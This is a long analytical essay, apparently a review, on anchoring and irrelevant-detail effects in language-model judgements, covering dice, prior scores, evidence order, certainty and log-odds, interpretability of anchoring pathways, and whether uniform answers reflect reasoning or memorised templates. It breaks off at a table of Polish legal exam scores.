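Most dice studies compare answers given after a low number with answers given after a high one. If the answers match, the experimenter concludes that the number had no influence, but seeing any number at all might have moved both answers equally.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note saying that the text was a revision and giving the earlier attempt's score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. With the note, seven of the models gave lower grades on average, by up to 0.7 points.

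For one piece of creative writing they looked at GPT-4.1's probabilities directly. Without the note, the first digit of the grade was 5 with a probability of 93%. With the note, it was 4 with a probability of practically 100%, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. A comparison of the four scores with each other would have shown a model that ignored them. (The researchers picked this text because the effect on it was strong. The note also contained more than a number, so the number may not have been the cause.)

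Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried a remedy on another text by telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and similar information. Before this warning, the grade rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier score. After it, the grade no longer rose with the earlier score, but the note still lowered the average grade by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 before. The warning made the answers uniform, but they still depended on the note.

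The definition of invariance requires the same answer without dice if their absence counts as an irrelevant detail. A study of the shoplifter case would need a version of the prompt without dice, to check that the model still gives a sentence of six months.

### Questions the model can already answer

An anchor has little effect on someone who knows the answer. A person who knows how many countries Africa has will give that number whatever the wheel lands on. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) pointed out in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* that the classic questions are therefore useless for testing GPT-3, which had read the answers. They instead used a quantity it could only estimate, the length of random strings of symbols.

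Shaki and colleagues gave GPT-3 snippets of computer code containing a small number (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90), followed by a string of 40 to 60 symbols whose length it had to fill in. In the simplest format, the average estimate was 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones. In two other formats, which gave the lengths of other strings as anchors, larger anchors produced clearly lower estimates. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 showed no anchoring effect. They recorded only its most probable answer to each query, which could have hidden small shifts, although averaging over 840 queries per format partly makes up for that.

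Jhang notes that a model that can recall the exact answer may reasonably ignore the anchor, whatever its source. This problem has grown as models have learned more. In 2025, Huang and colleagues selected questions that common models could not answer from memory. When Jhang tried out questions for his study, many from the same set, GPT-6.1 Sol and both versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash could recall so many of the answers that he dropped the anchoring tests he had planned for them. The test may therefore be least informative for the models whose answers shift least.

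This problem is smaller for sentencing, because no reference book lists the correct sentence for a particular shoplifter. But the case comes from a famous experiment that may be in many models' training data.

### Whether the resistance extends beyond numbers

Someone who judges a case on its facts should ignore dice and any other irrelevant detail. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the order of the evidence, a detail courts can hardly avoid. They summarised six real Polish criminal cases, each in an incriminating part and an exonerating part. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read the two parts in one order or the other and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), in 720 separate trials per model. Judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople had rated the same cases in an earlier study.

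| Rater | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Difference | Difference with an extra rating midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 | 1.77 |

The part presented last had more influence on the rating. GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to the order as people were, while GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive. In the trials shown in the final column, the rater also had to give a rating after the first part, which widened the gap for all three even though it added no information. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully narrowed its gap by about 0.3 points but did not close it.

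Jev, too, resisted some changes to the prompt but not others. Changing a car buyer's name, and so the ethnicity and gender it suggested, hardly affected the price Jev recommended. When the prompt stated ethnicity outright, the prices for Black and White buyers differed by only about $12, on a scale spanning $2,145. But when Jev had to choose between two safety programmes, it chose the one that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time with the programmes listed in one order and 65.6% of the time with the order reversed.

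If one irrelevant detail doesn't change a model's answers, that is therefore weak evidence that another won't. GPT-5.2's smaller shifts suggest that fewer such details affect newer models, but anyone who wants to rely on a model's judgement would have to test each kind of detail separately.

### What the step to reasoning still needs

Suppose a model passes all of these checks, so its probabilities stay the same with a 3, with a 9 and with no dice, on a case whose answer it could not have known. Has it judged the shoplifter on the facts?

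Some evidence connects resistance to anchoring with reasoning. The two models in SynAnchors that write out their reasoning had the lowest overall rates of anchoring. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the anchor had little effect. Their most successful remedy was to have a model set out a standard before answering, which reduced Llama-3.1-8B's share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7%.

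The same remedy made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-7B, which went from 40.0% to 40.8%. Lou and Sun found that asking GPT-4 and GPT-4o to reason step by step did little to reduce the influence of expert predictions. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' test of remedies, having GPT-4.1 analyse the text one criterion at a time increased the drop in its grade from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Reasoning sometimes protects against anchors, but not reliably enough for resistance to be a sign of reasoning. Nor does a model's failure to mention the anchor show that it reasoned past it, since a model reciting a template would not be expected to mention it either.

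The larger difficulty is that a template predicts the unmoved answer at least as well as reasoning does. Take some invented starting probabilities for three explanations of how a model sentences the shoplifter, and suppose the dice then turn out to have no effect:

| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance of no shift if true | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dice influence the answer | 40% | 10% | 7% |
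| The model reasons from the facts | 30% | 90% | 44% |
| The model uses a template | 30% | 100% | 49% |

The result raises the probability that the model reasoned, which may be why it feels like confirmation, but it raises the probability of a recited template slightly more. Both increases come almost entirely from ruling out the influence of the dice, so more dice totals or more runs would not show which explanation is right. High certainty can also keep an answer fixed, whether the model reached it by reasoning or by recitation.

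To tell whether a model is reasoning or following a template, researchers need to change the facts of the case. Imperatrice and colleagues used a single shoplifting case, so their dice experiment cannot show whether Jev would have given a first offender a lighter sentence. Bessis and colleagues used six cases and found that the choice of case explained roughly 125 times as much of the variation in GPT-5.2's ratings as the order of the evidence did, so GPT-5.2 was not giving every defendant the same rating. But the cases also differ in their charges, wording and other details, so a model could rate them differently without weighing the evidence.

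In another test, Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev which is more probable, that a person has a certain job or that the person has that job and also belongs to an activist group. The second can never be more probable than the first. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the classic version of the problem. On an edited version that required the same rule, it was wrong in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. In 30 further versions, it was wrong 54% of the time. These results show that a system can give 500 identical correct answers without reliably applying the rule behind them. The researchers note that this does not prove Jev had memorised the classic problem.

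To support the third premise, an experimenter would need to give a model pairs of cases that differ in only one relevant fact, and show that the sentence it imposes changes with that fact but not with the roll of the dice.

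## Confidence as another explanation for ignoring an anchor

A model may also keep its answer because it already gave that answer a very high probability. On this explanation, the dice do change the model's probabilities, but not enough to make another answer more likely. This can happen even if nothing in the model's processing identifies the dice as irrelevant to a criminal sentence.

### How a head start protects an answer

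Suppose a model has to choose between two sentences, six months and nine months. If six months has probability *p*, its log-odds are

*L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Log-odds of 0 mean that the two sentences are equally likely, and positive log-odds mean that six months is more likely. At temperature 1, *L* is also the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, which makes it a natural scale for measuring an anchor's effect. The probability of six months is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)).

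Now let a dice total of 9 take 1 off the log-odds of six months, however high they were before:

| Probability of six months before the dice | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after the dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.59 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.60 | 0.97 |

A favourite answer that starts at 0.60 falls to about 0.36, making nine months more likely. With the same push from the dice, a favourite that starts at 0.99 falls only to about 0.97 and remains the more likely answer. At temperature 0, the model still gives its favourite answer after this push if that answer started above about 0.73. Even at temperature 1, the model that started at 0.99 would answer nine months only about three times in a hundred runs, up from once.

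An ideal judge would behave differently. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence changes the log-odds by

ln[*P*(evidence | six months is right) / *P*(evidence | nine months is right)]

A roll of 9 is equally likely whichever sentence the woman deserves, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The dice should therefore not change the log-odds, even for a judge who is only 60% sure. Resistance is better evidence of good judgement when the model is unsure, because if its answer stays at 0.60 under every dice total, its initial confidence was too weak to hide much of an effect from the dice.

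Jev, the decision model that sentenced the shoplifter, rated the possible sentences almost equally, yet the dice barely moved its average sentence. High confidence cannot explain that, so the anchor's push must have been weak.

### Certainty and accuracy in six small models

Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested whether a language model's certainty predicts its resistance to an anchor. They used three versions each of a Llama model and a Qwen model, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The base versions had only learned to predict text. The instruction-tuned versions had also learned to follow requests, and the distilled versions had learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

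The 50 questions came from a collection of anchoring studies on people and had factual, numerical answers. One asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. Each model got the question alone, then after the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 64", then after the same sentence with 79. Owusu and Feldman rescaled the probabilities of nine fixed answers (64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79 for this question) to add up to 1, then compared them.

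They defined certainty as the highest of the nine probabilities when the prompt contained no anchor:

*C* = maxᵢ *P*(*yᵢ* | no anchor)

For the effect of the anchor, they used the total variation distance:

*TVD* = ½ Σᵢ |*P*(*yᵢ* | no anchor) − *P*(*yᵢ* | anchor)|

This is the amount of probability that moves from some answers to others. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves. With two answers, it equals the fall in the favourite's probability, so in the example above it is 0.24 for the favourite at 0.60 and less than 0.02 for the one at 0.99. They measured accuracy by the gap between the model's average answer without an anchor and the true value, relative to the true value.

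Testing six language models on 50 questions with two anchors gave 600 measurements. In a pooled regression, the coefficient for certainty was −0.037 (*p* = .001), meaning that the anchor shifted probability by about 4 percentage points less when certainty was one standard deviation higher. A mixed model, which allows for some questions and some language models shifting more than others, gave −0.052. Once the regression included certainty, accuracy had no detectable effect (*p* = .48). The main results held when Owusu and Feldman extended the test to 99 questions.

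Going by these results, a model that is sure Gandhi died at 70 should ignore the slot machine's number about as well as one that is equally sure of the right answer, 78. Likewise, if a model gave the shoplifter six months whatever the dice showed, that would be poor evidence that six months is the right sentence.

The link between certainty and resistance is partly arithmetic. The same shift in log-odds changes a probability of 0.99 less than one of 0.60, so certainty could predict the total variation distance even if anchors shifted the log-odds equally on every question. The finding therefore fits the head-start explanation, but it doesn't show that anchors shift the log-odds less when a model is certain. Comparing the shifts in log-odds could show that.

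Post-training, the training that follows the base stage, appeared to strengthen the link. In the pooled data, the coefficient for certainty was −0.012 for the base models, indistinguishable from zero, but about −0.084 for the instruction-tuned models and −0.066 for the distilled ones. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the base figure may be so close to zero because the two base models' certainties are not on the same scale. If so, post-training may have made certainty more comparable between models without making it protect more strongly against the anchor.

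They support this suggestion with a separate regression for each model. Llama's coefficient was almost the same before and after instruction tuning (−0.055 and −0.053). But the regressions are hard to interpret because each includes a separate term for every question, and each model has only one certainty value per question. The question terms should therefore leave nothing for certainty to explain.

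Anchoring also may not explain all the movement. High anchors moved more probability than low ones. In the instruction-tuned models, 78–86% of the shifts after a high anchor went towards it, but only 50–64% did after a low anchor, where chance would give 50%. Certainty may therefore have protected partly against general instability. The prompts without an anchor also lacked the slot-machine sentence, so adding any sentence might have caused part of the shift.

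The study tested small, openly available models that had to choose among nine fixed answers without writing out any reasoning. Its questions had factual answers that a model could have memorised. It is an open question whether certainty about a shoplifter's sentence would make a model equally resistant to an anchor.

### Certainty against relevant information

If a model ignores an anchor because it is confident in its answer, without checking whether the anchor is relevant, confidence should also make it ignore information that it ought to use. *ClashEval* (2024) compared models' answers from memory with their answers after reading a document on the question. When the probability a model gave its own answer was 10 percentage points higher, it preferred the document's answer less often, by 1 to 4.5 percentage points depending on the subject.

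Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found that this pattern depends on whether the model sees a false claim before or after it answers. Five models answered 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, and also saw a sentence asserting a wrong answer. The study used Wikipedia page views for each question's subject as a proxy for the model's certainty. When the false sentence came with the question, four of the five models accepted it at least 94% of the time, even for the most popular subjects. When a model had already given its own answer, it was less likely to accept the false sentence if the subject was popular. For example, Llama 4 Maverick accepted it for 85% of the obscure subjects but only 54% of the popular ones.

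A high starting probability therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its answer. *JevOut* (2026) describes a search for added passages that would change a decision model's right answer to a wrong one chosen in advance. Even when the right answer started with a probability of at least 90%, the search succeeded for 45.5% of Jev's decisions and for 59–67% of those of three other systems. These passages were selected to change the answer, so they are a much harder test than a number rolled on a pair of dice.

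The log-odds example may also overstate how well confidence protects against an anchor, because it assumes that the favourite keeps all of its log-odds when another answer appears in the prompt. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models gave their prior preference less than full weight in every combination of model and setting measured. If only half of the log-odds carried over before the anchor subtracted 1, a favourite with a probability of 0.99 would fall to 0.79 instead of 0.97.

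### Where anchors act inside a model

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, also tried to trace an anchor's influence through the prompt and through the model itself. The study computed the probability that six small models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, gave to every whole percentage from 0 to 100 as the answer to questions such as what share of UN members are Asian countries. A higher anchor usually raised the average answer. Raising the anchor from 10 to 65, the values used in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, typically raised the average by about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in that experiment.

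Valencia-Clavijo measured the anchor's contribution by dividing each prompt into four parts and testing all 16 combinations of them. The contribution is the average change in an answer's log-probability when the anchor is added to the other parts. In GPT-Neo-125M, a higher anchor often raised the estimate but lowered this contribution. One reason may be that the contribution is averaged over all 101 answers, so a boost for answers near the anchor looks the same as a boost for the rest. Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges that the method measures the influence of parts of the prompt and does not identify a mechanism inside the model.

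Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, did look inside. They turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options and put a slot-machine sentence before each. Their comparison prompts kept that sentence but replaced the number with a string of Xs, which removes the doubt about the extra sentence. They then measured how far the anchor lowered the score of the correct answer relative to the score of the option that matched the anchor. That difference is the log-odds between the two options, so it measures the push directly:

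| Model | Average change after a low anchor | Average change after a high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −0.78 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −1.28 | −2.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −3.69 | −7.10 |

The push of 1 in the example is thus realistic for the instruction-tuned Llama. A push of 7.10 would take a favourite from 0.99 down to 0.08, so certainty would be no defence against the average high anchor in the instruction-tuned Qwen. (The push may be smaller on questions where the model is certain, which these averages cannot show.)

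Owusu and colleagues looked for the connections that carry this push. They ran the prompt without a number, kept the signals along a chosen set of connections, and replaced the rest with signals from the run with the anchor. If the log-odds stay close to their value without the anchor, the chosen connections carry most of the anchor's effect. In the base Qwen model, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the difference in log-odds between the two runs for low anchors and nearly all of it for high ones. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the top 5% recovered only 41% for low anchors.

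Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of these top connections. Larger sets of connections that the researchers identified with one anchor also worked almost as well for the other, which suggests that both anchors act through largely the same route. This route lies mostly in the earlier layers of the Llama models and in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. Huang and colleagues had concluded that anchoring acts early after tracing ten questions through the instruction-tuned Llama, but that conclusion may not hold for other model families.

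Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections from the base version of Qwen recovered 92% of the difference in that version, while the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29% of it.

These maps show how a number reaches the answer when it has an effect, but not why a model resists one. An internal signal that responded differently to random and informative numbers, and blocked only the random ones, would be evidence that a model sorts numbers by relevance. Owusu and colleagues used only irrelevant numbers, so their experiment could not have found such a signal.

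A model may also block information without separating the relevant from the irrelevant. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examined entropy neurons, a small group of units in a model's last layer that affect how widely it spreads its probabilities. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, these neurons inhibited copying from the prompt, and disturbing them changed whether the model relied on the prompt or on its memory. The study did not test anchors, but if such neurons suppress any information that competes with a remembered answer, they could block a relevant fact as well as an irrelevant dice total.

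### When the facts produce the certainty

A defender of the model can reply that certainty is compatible with reasoning. A judge who has read a clear file is also certain and hard to sway, and we don't usually consider that a fault. Perhaps the twelve thefts and the penal code raised the probability of six months to 0.99.

That is possible, but a high probability does not show what produced it or how easily new evidence would change it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin. One observer has seen one head in two tosses, and another has seen twenty in forty. If both began with no view about the coin, both now put the probability of heads at 50%. After one more head, the first moves to 60% and the second only to 51%.

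Li and colleagues measured how firmly nine open models held such predictions by counting how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. For an ideal observer, 64 old tosses are worth 64 new ones. For the models, they were worth between 20 and 53 new ones when the prompt listed every toss, and between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the models with 8 billion. But when the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, the figure was between 58 and 67 with either prompt.

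This partly supports the defender, because it shows that a model's firmness can match its evidence. But the match depended on the written reasoning, and the models' answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. A sentencing file has no exact equivalent of 64 tosses, so it is harder to say how firm a model should be.

Another experiment by Jhang suggests that models do more than stick with an option they already favour. He asked them how likely one of two everyday options was to be the better choice for a person. Some prompts labelled one option as the current arrangement or the default and explained that the label was random. Others contained advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. Switching the advice from one option to the other moved the probability by more than 5 percentage points in every model, while Jhang's planned tests did not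 confirm any effect of the random labels. The models faced the same choices in both conditions, so an initial preference alone would not explain the difference. The advice must have had more influence than the labels, perhaps because the models gave weight to its source or only because it recommended an option outright.

If the defender is right, the model's certainty about the shoplifter's sentence should depend on how strongly the facts support it. To test this, an experimenter could take a case file for which the model gives six months a probability of 0.99, and either replace most of the facts with neutral text of the same length or add facts that point towards a different sentence. If the facts produced the certainty, removing them should lower it, and adding strong evidence for another sentence should make the model equally certain of that one. If the probability of six months stays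 at 0.99 with hardly any facts left, something other than the facts produced the certainty.

Adding the dice to the weakened file would then show why the answer had not changed before. Suppose the probability of six months has fallen to 0.60. If the answer now follows the dice, they had no effect earlier only because the facts had made the answer certain. If the dice still have no effect, the defender has a much better case that the model ignores them because they are irrelevant.

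## The counterargument that uniform answers are memorised templates

The case of the twelve-time shoplifter comes from a famous experiment, so a model that gives her six months whatever the dice show may have been trained on it. Critics of uniform answers argue that the model saw such cases in training, so it retrieves an answer instead of working one out and would give the same answer if the facts were different.

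None of these steps guarantees the next. A model trained on a case can still work out its answer, and a model that retrieves an answer can still check that it fits. "Memorised" is also imprecise, because it covers several processes that give the same answer to a familiar case but can give different answers if the case is changed.

### Four processes that can produce the same answer

An old riddle illustrates the differences. A father and his son are in a car crash. The father dies, and an ambulance takes the boy to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." How is this possible? The familiar answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. But if the mother had been in the car instead of the father and had died, the surgeon would presumably be the father, and the familiar answer would be wrong.

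A model may give the familiar answer by verbatim recall, reproducing the reply that followed the same text in its training data. Recall depends on the wording, so the model may not produce that reply if someone retells the riddle with a skiing accident and a dentist. Changing only "father" to "mother" may leave enough of the original text for the model to repeat the old reply.

A model that has memorised a template, rather than the riddle's exact wording, might answer "the mother" whenever a prompt contains an accident, a medical professional and the words "my son". It would then give the same answer when the riddle is retold. It would also give that answer if the mother were the one who died, because the template doesn't depend on which parent died.

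A model could instead have learned the rule that if one of a boy's parents is dead, a person who calls him "my son" is probably the other parent. If applied correctly, the rule gives "the mother" in the original riddle and "the father" in the altered version, whatever the wording.

Finally, post-training can narrow a model's answers in general. One common method rewards the model for answers that graders prefer and penalises it for moving far from its earlier probabilities. Let *p*₀(*y*) be the earlier probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) its reward, and *β* the strength of the penalty. The probabilities that best balance reward and penalty are

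*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / Σₖ *p*₀(*k*) exp(*r*(*k*)/*β*)

Training can turn a slight preference among graders into near-certainty in the model. Suppose a model starts with 40% on six months, 35% on five and 25% on eight, graders score six months 0.1 higher than the other two, and *β* is 0.02. The odds of six months then grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and its probability rises from 40% to 99%.

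But the reward can depend on the facts of the case. If graders slightly prefer two months for a first offender, the same training makes the model give her two months almost every time. Narrowing explains why repeated runs agree, but it doesn't show whether the answer depends on the facts.

| Process | Case retold in new words, same facts | Decisive fact changed, wording otherwise kept |
|---|---|---|
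| Verbatim recall | Familiar answer becomes less reliable | Familiar answer, now wrong |
| Template | Familiar answer | Familiar answer, now wrong |
| Rule, correctly applied | Familiar answer | New answer, and the right one |
| Narrowing by post-training | Little scatter | Little scatter, whichever answer comes out |

Narrowing can combine with any of the other processes. A dice study includes neither of the changes in the table, so its results fit all four processes.

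### The "correct answers" of GPT-3.5

The best-known example of uniform answers to questions that divide people comes from an old model, GPT-3.5. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) gave it the questions from 14 psychology studies in Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated well-known experiments on thousands of people. They ran each study about 1,000 times at temperature 1 and expected the runs to vary as people do.

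In six of the 14 studies, they hardly varied at all on a question that the planned analysis depended on, so the analysis was impossible. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded as if the question had one. They counted an answer as "correct" if at least 99% of runs gave it, and found nine such answers. They then reversed the order of the options:

| Question | Usual answer | Share in original order | Share in reversed order |
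|---|---|---|---|
| Own political orientation | Conservative | 99.6% | 0% |
| Praise for a chairman whose decision had a helpful side effect | A lot | 99.2% | 3.5% |
| A 1% chance of a film star's kiss, or of $50 | Kiss | 100% | 54% |
| Blame for a chairman whose decision had a harmful side effect | A lot | 100% | 94% |
| Pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people | Impermissible | 100% | over 99% |

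(The other four kept at least 92% of runs.)

The political question is the clearest case of a model giving nearly the same answer on every run while still being swayed by an irrelevant detail. When the options ran from liberal to conservative, 99.6% of runs chose "strongly conservative". With the order reversed, 99.3% chose "strongly liberal". A researcher who had used only one order could have reported that the model had firm political convictions, and a thousand more runs in that order would have made the report look even better supported.

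GPT-3.5 chose the last option both times, and it mostly did so on the praise question too. But on the blame question, which used the same kind of scale, 94% of runs still chose "a lot of blame" when that option came first. Perhaps position decided the answer only where the model had no strong tendency to choose an option for its content.

Verbatim recall explains the political answers poorly. No published text gives "strongly conservative" as the correct answer to a question about one's own politics, and a memorised answer should not depend on the order of the options. The label also did not fit the model's other answers well. Park and colleagues report that in runs where the model chose a liberal label, its later ratings of moral concerns were closer to those of human conservatives than to those of human liberals.

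Some of the uniform answers look more like good judgement. One study asked whether people would travel to a distant shop for a discount on either a cheap item or an expensive one. The saving was the same in both cases, so the choice should be too. People in Many Labs 2 were more willing to travel when the discount was on the cheap item (49% against 32%), whereas GPT-3.5 always chose to travel. It may have compared the totals, or it may choose to travel for any discount. The study did not vary the size of the saving, which would have distinguished these explanations.

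Other results show near-uniform answers that still respond to the case. GPT-3.5 judged an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat, as people do, but the difference was 9.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.78 in Many Labs 2. The effect was so large because the difference was divided by the very small variation in the model's answers. The model gave a different stock answer for each gift, which is consistent with its answers having narrowed while remaining somewhat sensitive to the case.

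In a follow-up, Park and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to take on the role of a person with randomly chosen characteristics, such as a 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree, and answer the question about pushing the man. GPT-3.5 still called the act impermissible in all 982 runs. It passed if the task was to judge the act, since the speaker's age and religion are irrelevant to that, but failed if the task was to imitate a varied group of people. In Many Labs 2, 17% of people thought the act permissible, which would correspond to about 167 of the 982 runs.

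GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and not all later models answer as uniformly. In *Alignment of Large Language Models in Solving Medical Ethical Dilemmas*, Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues gave fourteen models, including GPT-o1-preview, five medical versions of the trolley dilemma. Some models were inconsistent, and all of them at least occasionally put the best overall outcome above a moral duty. GPT-3.5 was given different dilemmas, so the contrast is only suggestive. Sensitivity to the order of options has not disappeared, as Jev's choices between two safety programmes showed in 2026.

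### Familiar cases with a changed fact

A direct way to test whether uniform answers are memorised templates is to change a famous case so that the famous answer is wrong. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) did this with lateral-thinking puzzles and medical-ethics cases in *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, running each question ten times on seven models.

The researchers report that the models frequently missed the twist and "often gave the 'expected' answer rather than adapting to the specifics of each case", in a passage reproduced by Mind Matters (2025). Soffer told Mount Sinai, the hospital group behind the study, that "simple tweaks to familiar cases" had exposed blind spots that clinicians can't risk.

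We would expect this failure if a model were recalling an answer or using a template, but not if it were applying a rule correctly. The study is therefore much better evidence for the critics than any number of unchanged answers to questions about dice. But Soffer and colleagues chose their main examples to illustrate where models struggled. These examples show that the failure happens, but not how often it would happen in a fair sample of cases. They also can't distinguish recall from a template, because that requires testing a reworded version as well as one with a new fact.

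Jev showed the same pattern on the question about a person's job and activist group, where it always got the classic version right and an edited version wrong. The edit removed whatever had produced the right answer, which is closer to what we would expect if Jev were recalling a memorised answer. A template tied to particular features of the wording would also produce this result.

A defender of the models can object that the familiar answer to an altered riddle is sometimes reasonable, because people misquote riddles. If nine in ten users who write "mother" instead of "father" do so by mistake, answering the original riddle gives most of them what they wanted. An experimenter can rule out this explanation by stating in the prompt that the change is deliberate, or by asking who died before asking who the surgeon is. The objection doesn't explain why a model would correctly answer that the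 mother died and still name her as the surgeon.

The objection is much weaker for medical cases. A doctor who describes a patient's situation is giving information about that patient, and a model that answers for a textbook case instead fails to use it.

### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, generalised the worry in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026. The paper starts by distinguishing moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, as explained by UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of co-author Joshua May's university. Most evaluations measure performance, since they mainly check whether models match human judgements, according to Snoswell, Kilov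 and Lazar in *Beyond Verdicts*.

The facsimile problem is that good performance may be only an imitation of competence. Later papers' descriptions of the problem differ more than they seem to. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes it as the lack of any guarantee in a model's architecture that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer displays. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as the difficulty of telling reasoning from the reproduction of training patterns. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a facsimile as imitating the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

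Uniform answers would be reassuring under the last description because they are at least stable, although a memorised template can be as stable as a principle. The example of the shoplifter who always gets six months illustrates the problem in the first two senses.

UAB Reporter describes three kinds of test that Haas and colleagues propose, which check for different processes. The first uses questions that models have not seen, which would rule out verbatim recall. The second repeats each scenario in different wordings and formats, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words. The third adds and removes details in each scenario, some morally relevant and some not. For example, deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the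 week makes no difference. A model that relies on a memorised template can pass the first two kinds of test, but it fails the third if the template doesn't take the party into account.

They also give an example designed to mislead a model that relies on a template. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes a father who donates sperm to help his son have a child, which superficially resembles incest but has different ethical implications. A model that condemned the arrangement as incest would be reacting to the resemblance. If it raised the child's unusual family relationships instead, it might reach the same verdict for a relevant reason, so a grader would have to read the reasons as well as the verdict. The example has now appeared in *Nature* and in the press, so it will not remain an unseen question for long.

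*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* proposes to test the reasons a model gives. Each common type of argument comes with critical questions, which the method puts to the model. The premise is that an imitated argument will fail when someone challenges its individual steps. That is doubtful for well-known arguments, because the standard objections and replies are probably in the training data too. It is more plausible for a new case, where a memorised reply may not fit.

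May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The argument in UAB Reporter supports a weaker conclusion, that nobody yet has a test that would establish competence. The lack of a test is a good reason not to infer reasoning from an answer that doesn't change, but it gives no reason to think the answer is a memorised template.

### Uniformity across models and people

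Critics also point out that models' answers are less varied than people's. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, three models answered 1,248 medical-ethics questions, and twelve physicians each answered a tenth of them. Pairs of models agreed 76.8% of the time, and pairs of physicians 55.9%. A model and a physician agreed 57.9% of the time, so models disagreed with physicians no more often than physicians disagreed with one another. The three models had also written the questions, which may have made it easier for them to agree.

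*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) similarly found that models matched people's judgements on real-life dilemmas when most people agreed, but failed to reproduce the range of opinion when people were divided. The models often appealed to the same values as people but relied disproportionately on a smaller set of them.

Uniform answers can arise without memorisation or a failure to weigh the case. Suppose 60% of people judge an act acceptable and 40% do not. A model that gives each answer as often as people do will agree with a randomly chosen person 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always says "acceptable" will agree 60% of the time. Any training that rewards agreement with individual human judgements therefore favours always giving the majority answer, even when the majority is slim. This narrowing can happen case by case, with the model answering "unacceptable" every time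 for a dilemma where most people judge the act unacceptable.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, a prompt that encouraged the model to consider a wider range of values reduced the gap substantially. The model evidently had the less common considerations available but rarely used them unless prompted, which also fits narrowing better than recall. This is a serious defect when a user wants to know how a jury might split, but when the user wants a verdict, a model that always gives the better-supported one may be doing what it should.

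### Judgments that looked right to the examiners at first

In one legal study, experts read the models' answers closely. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three models on the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates read a case and have two hours to draft a judgment. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, and a search system supplied them with laws and earlier rulings. The official examiners marked the models' work, and GPT-4o marked it separately using the official solution.

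| Model | Structure, examiners (of 20) | Legal provisions, examiners (of 30) | Total, examiners (of 100) | Total, GPT-4o (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | 0 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 1 | 0 | 8 | 85 |

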